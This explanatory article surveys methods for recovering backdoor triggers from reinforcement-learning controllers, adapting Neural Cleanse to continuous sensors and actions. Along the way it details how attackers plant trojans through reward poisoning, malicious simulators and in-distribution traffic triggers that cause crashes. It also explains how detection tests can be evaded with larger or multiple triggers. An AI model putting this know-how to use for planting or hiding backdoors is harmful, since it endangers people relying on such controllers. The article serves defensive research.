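# Reverse-engineering backdoor triggers in reinforcement-learning control policies

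## Control policies, backdoors and the original trigger search

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a numerical reward scores the result, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use it to produce controllers for robots, vehicles and industrial equipment. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in such a controller and that appears only when the controller's inputs contain a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. Trigger reverse-engineering, or trigger inversion, tries to recover that pattern from the finished controller by numerical optimization. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, and much of it depends on the inputs being images.

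### The control loop

For example, a water tank might have an inflow that nobody controls and a motorised valve on the outlet. Once a second, sensors measure the water level, the inflow and the valve's position. This vector of readings is the observation. A trained neural network, the policy, maps the observation to an action, which here is a valve opening anywhere between shut and fully open. The valve moves, which affects the water level, and the loop repeats with new readings. The observation can differ from the true physical state. If the level gauge sticks or someone tampers with its signal, the policy sets the valve using an incorrect water level.

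To train the policy, the designer writes a reward function that gives a number at every step, say a small positive one while the level stays near its set point and a large negative one when the tank overflows. A rollout is one simulated episode of the policy acting in its environment, and the return is the total reward over that rollout. Many training algorithms multiply a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Many also train a second network, the critic, to predict the remaining return. The critic guides training but isn't needed to run the controller.

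*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes the reinforcement-learning setting as a partially observable Markov decision process. This consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward function, the possible observations with their probabilities, and a discount factor. Reese and colleagues report that an attacker can often train a complete backdoor by changing only the reward function. They add that a policy network will usually accept some observations that its environment never produces, so triggers can lie outside normal operation as well as inside it.

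### How a backdoor gets in

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) defines a backdoored model as a single network that performs its main task on ordinary inputs and an attacker's task on inputs that carry the trigger. The definition suits controllers because it does not require the attacker to edit the input. The trigger may already occur in some unmodified inputs, provided they are few. The two tasks require different outputs on those inputs, so if they were common, the network would do badly at one task or the other.

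A controller's main task is to earn return, so *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker's aims as two quantities to minimise. The first is the gap between the policy's action and a target action whenever the trigger is present. The second is the gap in expected return, when the trigger is absent, between the backdoored policy and a clean policy trained with the same algorithm but no backdoor. If the attacker achieves the second aim, the backdoored policy passes any acceptance test based on average return in normal operation.

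An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering the reward. Reese and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled robot to drive to a green target and avoid a red obstacle, using a lidar, a sensor that measures the direction and distance of objects. Other objects moved randomly around the scene. When those objects instead held set positions relative to the robot, such as flanking or tailing it, the reward changed sign, and the robot learned to pursue the obstacle. The attack in *SleeperNets* (2024) refines reward poisoning by waiting until an episode ends, so the attacker can use everything that happened in it to decide what to alter. The paper claims provable guarantees, in the limit, that the backdoor works and that the policy stays near-optimal at its intended task.

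An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the training data. The attack in *BACKDOORL* (2021) does this in two-player games using imitation learning, in which a network copies recorded behaviour. The attacker mixes recordings of an expert facing an ordinary opponent with recordings of a fast-failing player facing an opponent who performs the trigger. The victim's network learns both behaviours. At run time the attacker plays the trigger moves without tampering with the victim's input.

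Rathbun and colleagues showed that a malicious simulator can implant a backdoor even if it can neither alter nor read the rewards. In their attack, Daze, the simulator occasionally adds the trigger to an observation. If the policy then chooses an action far from the target action, the simulator executes random actions instead of the policy's for a while, which lowers return in almost any useful task. If the policy chooses the target action, the simulation continues normally. Ordinary training therefore teaches the policy to take the target action when the trigger is present. The backdoor still worked after the policy was transferred to a physical robot, which accelerated into a collision at a crossing when the trigger appeared.

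### What the inspector has to work with

The inspector is the person who must decide whether to trust a policy that someone else trained. They have the policy's weights, so they can compute its action for any observation, as well as the gradient, the rate at which that action changes as each reading changes. They can run rollouts in a simulator and sometimes have the critic, though a supplier who ships only what the controller needs will leave it out. The inspector has no example of the trigger and no poisoned training episode.

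The inspector needs independent reasons to trust the simulator. Given Daze, a simulator from the policy's supplier hardly meets that requirement.

An inspector who doesn't know the original trigger needs another way to tell whether the search has succeeded. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), a defence that searches for triggers among an opponent's action sequences, counts a sequence as a valid trigger if it leads to low return. This test is workable, but it also accepts natural weaknesses, which are input changes that would make a clean policy fail too. A search result is therefore only a candidate trigger until further checks confirm it.

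### Neural Cleanse

Later work on trigger inversion mostly builds on *Neural Cleanse* or uses it as a baseline. Wang, Yao and colleagues published this method in 2019 to find backdoors in image classifiers, networks that assign each image one label from a fixed list. They mainly studied an attack in which the attacker stamps a white square covering about 1% of the image on some of the training images and relabels them with a target label. Across four recognition tasks, the resulting networks assigned the target label to more than 97% of stamped test images, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2.62 percentage points.

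Neural Cleanse estimates, for each label, the smallest change that makes a classifier assign that label to every image, then looks for a label whose change is suspiciously small. Making a clean network classify an arbitrary image as, say, a "stop sign" takes a large change, whereas in a backdoored network, adding a small square to any image is enough. The smallest change for the target label can therefore be no larger than the planted trigger, and it should be far smaller than the change for any other label.

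It describes a change by a mask m and a pattern p, and applies them to a clean image x to give

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At 0 the pixel keeps its original colour, at 1 the pattern replaces it, and in between the two blend. Real attackers had used masks of plain zeros and ones. The search allows fractions because x′ then varies smoothly with m and p, and gradient descent, which improves a solution in small steps along the slope, can adjust both.

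For a suspected target label t, the search minimises over m and p

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ‖m‖₁

across a set of clean images. Here f is the classifier and ℓ is cross-entropy, a classification loss that is small when the network puts high probability on t. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's entries, roughly the number of pixels that the pattern replaces, and λ sets how much classification success the search will give up for a smaller mask. With λ too high the mask vanishes and nothing happens; with λ too low the search may repaint half the picture. Wang and colleagues let the program adjust λ as it runs so that more than 99% of the clean images still end up at t.

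The program then repeats the search for every label. For a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, this took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Some larger networks would have needed up to 17 days. The ranking of labels by mask size settles after about ten iterations, so Wang and colleagues stopped each search early, then completed it only for the 100 most suspicious labels and, for comparison, a random 100. This reduced the time for the face-recognition network from 5.2 hours to 1.3.

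Neural Cleanse then tests whether the smallest mask is abnormally small, using the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect. The MAD is the median of the distances between each mask size and the median size. A label's anomaly index is its own distance divided by 1.4826 × MAD, where the constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

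Suppose a classifier has seven labels and the searches return these (invented) mask sizes:

| Label | Mask size | Distance from median (63) | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 49 | 4.13 |
| B | 52 | 11 | 0.93 |
| C | 60 | 3 | 0.25 |
| D | 63 | 0 | 0.00 |
| E | 66 | 3 | 0.25 |
| F | 71 | 8 | 0.67 |
| G | 93 | 30 | 2.53 |

The distances in order are 0, 3, 3, 8, 11, 30 and 49, so MAD is 8 and the denominator is 11.86. Label A has the highest index, 4.13. Label G's index also exceeds 2, but the test ignores it because its mask is unusually large, which means only that the label is hard to reach. The inspector concludes that somebody planted a backdoor aimed at A. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) uses the same arithmetic to give the whole network one score, the index of its smallest mask.

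Small changes to the list can make the test miss a backdoor. If the attacker had used a bigger trigger, so that A's mask came out at 45, its index would be 1.52 and the network would pass. If the attacker had planted backdoors for three of the seven labels, giving masks of 14, 15 and 16 in place of the first three sizes, MAD would rise to 30 and the smallest mask would score only 1.10. The test would then miss all three backdoors, even though the backdoored labels are still a minority.

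Wang and colleagues observed both effects. All six of their main backdoored networks scored above 3 and all the clean counterparts below 2, although in the 1,283-label network the test also flagged 23 labels that nobody had attacked. On a traffic-sign classifier with 43 labels and 32-by-32-pixel images, detection failed when the trigger square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, and became very difficult when more than eight labels each had their own backdoor. With that many backdoors, the searches still recovered the right triggers, but the comparison between labels failed.

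A recovered trigger need not look like the planted one, either. For the white-square attacks it appeared in the right place, usually a little smaller. For a different attack, which designs its trigger to excite particular neurons, the recovered mask had a size of 311 against 3,481 for the original and sat elsewhere in the picture, and yet it set off the same misbehaviour. The difference mattered when Wang and colleagues tried to repair that network by removing the neurons that the recovered trigger activated most. The recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, while the original still worked 87.3% of the time. (Retraining the network to ignore the recovered trigger worked much better, and cut the original's success to 3.7%.)

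*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports two further faults in the Neural Cleanse search. The search can stall in a local minimum, a solution that no small step improves, and so miss the patches it was meant to find. It can also produce a near-perfect "trigger" for a label nobody poisoned. Neural Cleanse nevertheless remains a standard baseline. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), for example, runs it with the same mask penalty and median test, plus a term that discourages ragged masks.

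### What the search assumes, and what a controller breaks

Its record on reinforcement learning is weaker. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which compares several defences on backdoored policies, attributes Neural Cleanse's poor results to inaccurate trigger reconstruction and SHINE's results to better reconstruction. SHINE and BIRD both restore triggers using methods specific to reinforcement learning. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in their programme's competitions, but they also found that techniques seldom transferred from one kind of network to another without substantial rework. The reinforcement-learning detector they present among the inversion methods learns to recognise backdoored policies from the gradients of their outputs, without explicitly inverting a trigger. To learn this, it needs a collection of policies already known to be clean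 or backdoored.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the network it inspects has a finite set of labels, that the trigger is one fixed patch, that every input number is a pixel value in the same units, and that a single output is enough to show that the trigger worked.

Continuous actions have no finite set of labels, so the tank's valve openings cannot be searched one by one. Dividing the valve's range into bins creates a finite set, but neighbouring bins call for much the same change of input. One planted trigger would therefore probably shrink several masks together, which is the case where the median test failed above. The test can also fail when a policy has only a few discrete actions. CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart balances a pole, has two actions, push left and push right. With only two mask sizes, both are equally far from their median, so both always score 1/1.4826, or 0.67,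 and the test can never flag either, however different they are.

In almost any controller with mixed sensors, the inputs are not in comparable units. Counting replaced pixels is a reasonable measure of how much a picture has changed because every pixel has the same brightness range. *UNIDOOR* (2025) plants backdoors that are triggered by setting a single reading to a chosen value. On CartPole, one trigger is a cart velocity of 100 and another is a pole angle of −0.42. Each replaces one of four readings, so each has a mask size of 1. The mask shows which reading changed, but not how far it moved or whether the sensor could ever report that value.

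The assumption that an attack's success is visible in a single output fails when the damage builds up over time. An attack on a classifier succeeds with one wrong label, but one second with the valve in the wrong position barely affects a tank. No valve opening is wrong in itself either, since fully open is the correct action when the tank is about to overflow. The assumption holds up better for backdoors that force a particular action, because the distance between the policy's output and the target action can be measured at every step. But only the attacker knows the target action, so an inspector would have to guess it or search for it as well.

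Of the original search's assumptions, the fixed patch is the most likely to hold for control policies. A *UNIDOOR* trigger is a fixed patch one reading wide, which the mask-and-pattern formula describes well. But the flanking trigger of Reese and colleagues is a relation between the robot and the objects moving around it, which can produce many different lidar readings, and the trigger in *BACKDOORL* is a series of moves. No single mask m and pattern p can describe either of them, and the inspector does not know beforehand which kind of trigger the policy contains, if any.

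## Describing the trigger to be found

A program searches for a trigger by adjusting a list of numbers. The inspector must first choose a rule, called the parameterization, that turns those numbers into a changed observation, as Neural Cleanse does with its mask and pattern. The search can find only triggers that this rule can produce. If the planted trigger is a formation of moving objects and the rule only shifts each sensor reading by a constant, the search cannot recover the formation, however long it runs. At best it will find a shift that sets off the same behaviour.

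Many published triggers for control policies take one of four forms: a constant offset, readings overwritten with fixed values, a region of states, or a relation between objects. A sequence of moves by another agent fits none of these forms and needs a different kind of search. In the formulas below, s is the observation, sⱼ is its j-th reading, and s′ is what the policy receives when the trigger is present.

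### Offsets and overwritten readings

The simplest rule adds the same vector to every observation:

s′ = s + δ

The vector δ has one entry per reading, so it has three entries for the tank controller, which observes level, inflow and valve position. Physically, each entry is a constant amount by which a sensor reads too high or too low.

Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, used the slightly wider family as + b in LavaWorld, a grid puzzle where the program must reach a goal square and avoid lava. For each policy they picked either a number between 20 and 200 to add or a multiplier between 10 and 24. They applied it to every entry of the observation and kept the remainder after division by 256. The backdoored policies walked into lava in 98% of triggered episodes. An offset search can represent the additive triggers, as long as no entry wraps around, but not the multipliers.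 A multiplier of 10, for example, raises an entry of 1 by 9 and an entry of 5 by 45, so no single δ can reproduce it.

The second rule replaces some readings and leaves the others alone:

s′ⱼ = vⱼ if j is in the set I, and s′ⱼ = sⱼ otherwise

This is the Neural Cleanse formula with a mask of zeros and ones. It corresponds to a gauge stuck at a chosen value, so the level reading no longer rises and falls with the water, as it still would with an offset.

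In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how a backdoor is affected by which reading the trigger overwrites and what value it inserts. Their triggers overwrite one reading with one value from its valid range, so the inspector has to find only that reading and value. Across nine simulated control tasks, they scored each backdoored policy by the harmonic mean of its normal performance and the rate at which the trigger produced the target action, with 1 as a perfect score. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, overwriting only the most influential reading scored 0.98, while overwriting half or all of the readings scored 0.97. Since overwriting more readings did not raise the score, it makes sense to search one reading at a time first.

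Li and colleagues also found that backdoors tended to work better on readings that strongly influenced the policy's output. An inspector could rank readings by influence to decide which to check first. This ranking may be less reliable than Li and colleagues' because they measured influence before inserting the backdoor, while the inspector has only the finished policy.

The planted value is unlikely to be extreme. On Hopper, the highest and lowest values observed for the chosen reading scored 0.41 and 0.43, the midpoint scored 0.73, and the value that Li and colleagues found by optimization scored 0.98. Testing a controller only at the two ends of each sensor's range would probably miss such a trigger. Trying 100 values for each of the tank's three readings, one reading at a time, gives only 300 candidates. Varying two readings at once gives 30,000, and the count keeps multiplying with each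 added reading, so the search needs gradients.

Li and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on backdoored policies for four of the tasks, and it found none of the triggers, even though its mask and pattern can represent each one exactly. A search that can represent the trigger can still fail if it measures success or trigger size badly.

### Regions of states

A state-region trigger is a condition on the observation. The backdoor is active whenever s lies in some region R, however it got there. The simplest region is a box:

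lⱼ ≤ sⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every j in the set I

Suppose the tank controller misbehaves whenever the level is between 70% and 72% of full. Overwriting the level reading with 71% activates this backdoor from any starting state, so a search using the overwriting rule can find it without locating the edges of the range. The offset rule does badly because each offset works only for a few true levels. Adding 20 percentage points, for example, activates the backdoor only when the true level is between 50% and 52%. A search that averages success over many observations would find no offset that works well.

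In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted triggers in the control policy of a self-driving car. Human drivers on a crowded, single-lane ring road 230 metres long produce waves of braking and accelerating, which the trained car smooths out by adjusting its own speed. Its policy observes the car itself and the car in front (the leader), and a trigger is a combination of their speeds and the gap between them.

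One backdoor brings the congestion back. Another makes the car crash into the one in front, whose driver can then claim on the insurance because many countries always hold the driver behind at fault. The crash attack also worked on a two-lane ring. The table gives speeds in metres per second, gaps in metres and accelerations in metres per second squared, with negative values for braking.

| Attack | Centre of the region (own speed, leader's speed, gap) | Readings at activation | Backdoored policy | Clean policy |
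|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, one lane | 3.94, 3.35, 12.31 | 3.99, 3.64, 13.45 | −2.1 | +0.18 |
| Crash, one lane | 4.02, 1.99, 2.36 | 3.99, 2.23, 2.17 | +0.78 | −2.98 |
| Crash, two lanes | 4.49, 2.37, 2.56 | 3.80, 1.81, 2.08 | +0.09 | −0.98 |

Each value here is normal for slow traffic on its own. In the crash attack, the combination of a short gap and a leader moving at half the car's own speed distinguishes the trigger, and this is also when braking matters most.

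Wang, Sarkar and colleagues define the regions by inequalities. For the braking part of the congestion attack, the car's own speed must be within 10% of 4 metres per second (3.6 to 4.4). The gap must be close to a critical distance, below which a human driver would have to brake hard if the car ahead slowed abruptly. That distance varies between drivers, so the region has no exact limit on the gap. Another inequality concerns the car behind, which an inspector can leave out of the search because the single-lane policy does not observe it.

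The same policy has another region, at lower speeds, that makes it accelerate. Five seconds after the forced braking, readings of 3.16, 2.19 and 12.99 produced an acceleration of 0.59, and stop-and-go waves returned about 20 seconds later. A search that stops at its first success could find only one of the two regions.

The activation readings in the table are some way from the centres. In the two-lane case, they are so far away that the car accelerated at only 0.09, when the attack called for 0.69. The backdoor's effect apparently fades gradually with distance from the centre, which should help a gradient search, because a candidate near the region already shows part of the effect. The two-lane case also shows that an action can reveal little by itself, since an acceleration of 0.09 is barely noticeable, but the car should have been braking and crashed a second later.

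In normal driving, these policies are hard to tell from clean ones. Without the trigger, the single-lane crash policy earned an average return of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean policy. With the trigger, the backdoored policy crashed in all 20 randomly initialised traffic simulations that Wang, Sarkar and colleagues tried.

### False readings and real states

The driver of the leading car caused the single-lane crash by slowing to 2.2 metres per second for one second. The self-driving car's sensors measured the true speeds and gap, and nobody altered its data. The attacker had put the physical system being controlled, which control engineers call the plant, into the trigger state.

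Let z be the true state of the plant and h(z) the readings that working sensors give for it. A trigger made of false readings leaves the plant at z, but the policy acts on readings other than h(z). A physical trigger moves the plant to a new state z*, and the policy acts on the true readings h(z*). In a simulator, the inspector tests for the first kind of trigger by altering the observation before it reaches the policy, and for the second by setting the plant's state and letting the simulator compute the observation.

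The two tests can give opposite results on the same observation. Suppose the tank's level reading is 95% and the policy opens the valve fully. If the tank is 95% full, the policy has prevented an overflow. If the tank is actually half full, the policy drains it, but any competent policy would do the same with that reading. Harm is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor when the readings are false, and stronger evidence when they are true, because the policy then acted badly despite having correct information.

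False readings can also be physically inconsistent over time, as when the level reading stays at 71% while inflow exceeds outflow. A policy that receives one observation at a time cannot detect this inconsistency, so the search may return such a trigger without any sign that it is impossible in a working plant.

Ashcraft and Karra (2021) defined this difference in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, using Ω for the set of observations that the environment can produce. An in-distribution trigger is a pattern in observations that belong to Ω. They call a pattern in observations outside Ω a simple trigger, and later work calls it an out-of-distribution trigger. In their example, a policy for the video game Breakout observes the ball's speed, direction and location, and the in-distribution trigger is one particular combination of the three that can occur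 in ordinary play.

An attacker who uses an out-of-distribution trigger has to alter the data after the sensor digitises it and before the policy receives it. Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues consider this access unrealistic for most systems. An in-distribution trigger doesn't require it, because the sensor records the trigger whenever the world is in the right state. The attacker can create that state, as the driver of the leading car did, or wait for it to occur.

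Sometimes the policy causes the trigger by doing its task. Ashcraft and Karra planted a backdoor in one member of a team of pursuers that must surround a randomly moving target. The backdoored pursuer held back when the team was one step away from surrounding the target.

A trigger that can occur naturally may occur during testing, which risks exposing the backdoor. The attacker therefore needs a rare trigger, but the definition does not guarantee rarity, because membership of Ω means only that an observation is possible. With continuous readings, any exact combination of values has probability zero, so it is more useful to measure how often the plant comes close enough to the trigger to activate the backdoor.

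Ashcraft and Karra expected in-distribution triggers to be harder to detect, because detectors typically look for anomalies. The traffic results support this. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues gave two outlier-detection methods 80,000 normal samples mixed with 800 trigger samples, and neither method could separate them. An inspector who has only the trained policy would not have any trigger samples.

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues also checked in advance that their triggers were not outliers. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average of the normal data, adjusted for each reading's spread and the correlations between readings. The centres of the single-lane triggers were at 15.48 and 8.8, inside a threshold of 26.98 chosen to enclose 99% of normal samples. That threshold is loose, since for three normally distributed readings a 99% threshold would be about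 3.4. The simulated leading car produced the triggers just by changing speed, which is stronger evidence that they can occur in real traffic.

If the data path between sensor and policy is secure, the inspector can ignore out-of-distribution triggers and search only the observations that the plant can produce. Otherwise, the inspector also has to search outside Ω, where the policy has had little or no normal training and even a clean policy may behave strangely.

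### Two blocks beside a robot

The flanking trigger that Reese and colleagues describe comes from the Modified Safety Gymnasium environment. Ashcraft and colleagues specify that the green target and the red obstacle are circles, and the wandering objects are teal blocks. The robot can push the blocks, which slows it down, but they do not directly affect its reward.

The robot's lidar detects objects in every direction and, as Reese and colleagues explain, has one channel for each type of object. In the original Safety Gym, on which the environment is based, each set of lidar readings has 16 beams at equal angles, according to *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021). If the modified version keeps that layout, the policy receives 16 numbers about the blocks, each covering 22.5 degrees of the surroundings.

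The trigger is an arrangement of two blocks around the robot. If p is the robot's position and θ its heading, block i stands at

pᵢ = p + d · (cos(θ + φᵢ), sin(θ + φᵢ)) for i = 1, 2

The distance d was 0.5 in every experiment. For each trigger, Ashcraft and colleagues drew the angle φ₁ at random from the full circle, then placed the other block at least 30 degrees away from it. In triggered episodes, the simulator moved both blocks with the robot to maintain the arrangement.

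At each step the ordinary reward is

G − ½αH, with α = 1 − min(D, 1)

where G is how much closer the robot's current velocity will bring it to the green circle in the next step, H is the same for the red circle, and D is its distance from the red circle. The penalty for approaching the red circle is therefore zero beyond a distance of 1 and grows as the robot gets nearer. Reaching the green circle also earns a bonus, and touching the red one incurs a penalty. In triggered episodes the two circles swap roles throughout.

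Ashcraft and colleagues trained 80 fully connected networks with two or three hidden layers of 181 or 256 units. For each combination of depth and width, they trained ten clean and ten backdoored networks. They trained half of the networks with only the two trigger blocks in the scene and the other half with four blocks.

| Policies | Reached green, no trigger | Reached red, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
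| Clean | 99% | 3–4% |
| Backdoored | 98% | 98% |

The size of the network made almost no difference. Ashcraft and colleagues selected their grid-puzzle models for success but did not select these 80, so the figures reflect how readily policies learn this backdoor. As a control, the clean policies faced the same blocks in the same positions and almost never drove to the red circle, so the blocks do not push or confuse an ordinary policy into that behaviour.

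The *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024), from the US standards institute NIST, provides a public set of clean and poisoned policies trained in Safety Gymnasium. An inspector can use it to test a search on policies whose status is known.

It is debatable whether the trigger is in-distribution. Two wandering blocks can end up on either side of the robot at any moment, but they are very unlikely to stay there for a whole episode as it moves. Ashcraft and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the general question open. It doesn't arise for their own networks, which process one observation at a time and so cannot distinguish a momentary arrangement from a sustained one.

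They also argue that brute force is unlikely to find the arrangement, because a continuous space contains practically infinitely many. The difficulty depends on how much the inspector already knows. Suppose that blocks within 5 degrees of the right angles are close enough to activate the backdoor. An inspector who knew that the trigger was two blocks at distance 0.5 could test positions every 10 degrees around the circle, which would leave only 630 pairs to try.

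Without that knowledge, the inspector has to search about 65,000 arrangements of two blocks if each block has ten possible distances. At 20 rollouts per arrangement, the search takes 1.3 million rollouts. Four blocks have about 700 million arrangements. The inspector also doesn't know beforehand whether the trigger depends on the blocks or on something else, such as the robot's speed or the positions of the circles.

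The assumed 5 degrees may be wrong in either direction. Ashcraft and colleagues found that in another of their environments, where the trigger is a pattern of coloured wall squares, backdoored policies often misbehaved when they saw a similar pattern. Further training on patterns that nearly matched the trigger made the policies more selective. An attacker can therefore narrow a trigger deliberately, and halving the tolerance on two angles quadruples the number of pairs to test.

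Waiting for the blocks to line up by themselves is no better. Even if both blocks always stayed near the robot, they would be in the right two of those 360 positions only about once in 65,000 steps, or once in 65 full-length episodes. When they did line up, the robot would probably turn towards the red circle for a few steps and then recover when the blocks moved.

The inspector can search for this trigger over the angles and the distance, three numbers that always describe an arrangement the blocks can physically form. They can also search by overwriting entries in the blocks' lidar channel. Because the angles are fixed relative to the robot's heading, the two blocks appear as nearly constant values in the same entries at every step. Ashcraft and colleagues point out that this has much the same effect as setting those entries by hand, so a mask and pattern is a reasonable approximation of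 this trigger.

Overwriting fixed entries in the observation would poorly describe a looser relation, such as two blocks on opposite sides of the robot at any angle, because the affected entries would change as the blocks circled. A search based on overwriting can also return readings that no arrangement of blocks would produce, such as a block touching the robot in every direction at once. However, it does not require the inspector to guess how many blocks the attacker used.

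## Choosing an objective when actions are continuous

A trigger search also needs an objective, a number that measures how close each candidate trigger comes to activating a backdoor. Continuous actions have no labels to use as targets, so the inspector has to build the objective from the actions themselves. The right objective depends on what the backdoor makes the policy do.

A targeted search looks for a change that brings the action close to a value the inspector has chosen. An untargeted search looks for one that moves the action far from what the policy would otherwise do. A consistency search looks for one that makes the policy take nearly the same action in every state.

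In the formulas below, T is the change being tested, so the policy receives T(s) instead of the observation s. π(s) is the policy's action given s, or its average action if the policy adds randomness. The observations s₁ to s_N come from normal rollouts, and the penalty λ·size(T) favours small changes, as in Neural Cleanse.

The table gives invented valve openings for the tank controller in four states. The last three columns show what a targeted search (aiming for a shut valve), an untargeted search and a consistency search would each measure before the penalty.

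| Case | Valve openings (%) | Mean distance from shut | Mean change from normal | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 0 | 22.4 |
| Backdoor that shuts the valve | 5, 6, 4, 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.7 |
| Backdoor that reverses the control | 80, 60, 40, 20 | 50 | 40 | 22.4 |
| Clean policy, level reading stuck at 95% | 98, 99, 100, 99 | 99 | 49 | 0.7 |

### Aiming at a chosen action

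For a target action a*, the targeted search minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(T(sᵢ)) − a*‖ + λ·size(T)

This objective matches the attacker's in Daze, where Rathbun and colleagues measure the distance as the largest error on any actuator. A sum of squared errors is probably easier for the inspector to minimise, because it gives a gradient for every actuator at once.

The inspector doesn't know a*, so they have to repeat the search over a grid of possible actions. With k settings for each of d actuators, the grid has kᵈ points. The tank has one valve, so testing it in 10% steps from shut to fully open takes 11 searches. Two valves would take 121, and a robot with six motors would take about 1.8 million, or 20 days at one second per search.

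A coarser grid makes the search much faster. With three settings per motor, the 729 searches take 12 minutes. The grid doesn't have to contain the attacker's exact action. If a backdoor sets the valve to 37%, a search aiming for 40% can still find the trigger and will end up 3 points short. But if the spacing is too wide, the shortfall can become as large as the error that ordinary changes leave, and then the trigger no longer stands out. It makes sense to start with the extreme settings, since an attacker who wants quick damage will often choose one. The backdoored robot that Rathbun and colleagues crashed, for example, had "accelerate" as its target action.

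The targeted search is also most prone to false positives when the target action is extreme. With a* = 100%, it will return the stuck level reading in the table's last row for both clean and backdoored policies. A small change that produces an extreme action is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless the same change fails to produce that action in a clean policy.

### What Neural Cleanse found in TrojDRL

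A targeted search also fails if the backdoor has no target action. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues showed this in *TrojDRL* by running Neural Cleanse on policies with four discrete actions for the Atari game Breakout. They had planted two kinds of backdoor, both triggered by a grey square of 3 by 3 pixels in the top left corner of the screen.

For the targeted backdoor, the attacker gave the policy a reward of +1 for taking the target action when the square was present and −1 for any other action. Across five games, poisoning only 20,000 of 80 million training states made the policies choose the target action at least 99% of the time when the square was present. For the untargeted backdoor, the attacker substituted random actions and rewarded all of them with +1. The policy learned that any action was good when the square was present, so it chose almost at random.

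The targeted and untargeted backdoors did similar damage. In Breakout, the player lost a life after an average of 24 triggered frames with the strongest targeted attack and 32 with the untargeted one, compared with 822 for a clean policy.

Neural Cleanse recovered a trigger close to the original on the targeted policy. On the untargeted policy, it returned four triggers, one for each action, and none was the planted square. Kiourti and colleagues explain that Neural Cleanse's optimization assumes a targeted attack. The planted square doesn't force any one action, so it is not a solution to any of the four searches.

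Ashcraft and colleagues cite this work as showing that Neural Cleanse fails on TrojDRL policies, but it succeeded on the targeted policy. That success is only modest evidence, because it came from one game and Kiourti and colleagues judged it visually. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger can recognise a suspicious square in the corner of a screen, but would have nothing similar to recognise in a list of altered sensor values.

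In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) tested the targeted case by using Neural Cleanse to tell triggered time steps from ordinary ones in three Atari games. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random triggered step as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. Neural Cleanse scored 0.69 on Pong, 0.74 on Breakout and 0.70 on Space Invaders, while the best method they tested on these games averaged 0.90.

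They also tried backdoors written as an ordinary "if" statement that switches to a separate harmful policy. On these, a version of Neural Cleanse that needs no access to the policy's weights scored exactly 0.5. If the action doesn't begin to change until the trigger is complete, any objective based on actions gives nearby candidates the same score, which leaves nothing to guide the search. An inspector who has the supplier's code can at least look for such a switch directly.

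### Moving the action away from normal

The untargeted search does not require a guess about the attacker's action. It maximises

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(T(sᵢ)) − π(sᵢ)‖ − λ·size(T)

This objective needs only one search, or a few from different starting points in case one stalls, regardless of the number of actuators. It can find backdoors that shut the valve, reverse the control or make it erratic, because all of these move the action away from normal.

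A controller is useful because it reacts to its readings, so a large change in the readings should produce a large change in the action even when the policy is clean. In the table, the clean policy with a stuck level reading moves the valve by 49 points on average, further than either backdoor does. Without the penalty on size, the search would rank this harmless response above both planted triggers. With the penalty, the search will tend to find the reading the policy is most sensitive to, and a clean policy has such a reading too.

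If the inspector has a clean policy for the same task, they can subtract the change in its actions under the same T. This removes the responses both policies share but leaves the differences found between any two separately trained networks, which may be large for readings absent from both networks' training.

The untargeted objective can also miss a backdoor that suppresses a reaction. In the two-lane traffic attack of Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, the backdoored car accelerated slightly when a clean policy would have braked. If both cars had been holding a steady speed until then, the trigger changed the clean car's action about ten times as much as the backdoored car's, so the clean policy looks more suspicious. This happens because the objective measures change from π(s), the policy's action before the trigger. When the trigger is a real change in the physical system, the correct action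 changes too, so π(s) no longer indicates what the policy should do.

### Requiring the same action in every state

A backdoor that forces one action makes the policy stop responding to its situation. A consistency search looks for this directly. With d actuators, it minimises

(1/d) Σⱼ Var(πⱼ(T(s))) + λ·size(T)

where Var is the variance of actuator j's setting across the sampled observations. One search covers all possible target actions, so the cost no longer grows with a grid.

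A targeted search becomes a consistency search if the program can adjust a* as well as T and measures distance by squared error. For any given T, the best a* is the average of the actions π(T(sᵢ)), and the remaining error is their variance. A successful consistency search therefore also reveals the target action, which is the average action under the recovered change. The inspector can then run one targeted search at that value to refine the candidate.

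The observations in the sample must normally require different actions. If the inspector records the tank only in steady operation, with the valve always near 50%, the variance is already low before the search begins. Dividing each actuator's variance by its normal variance reveals this problem and puts actuators with different ranges on the same scale.

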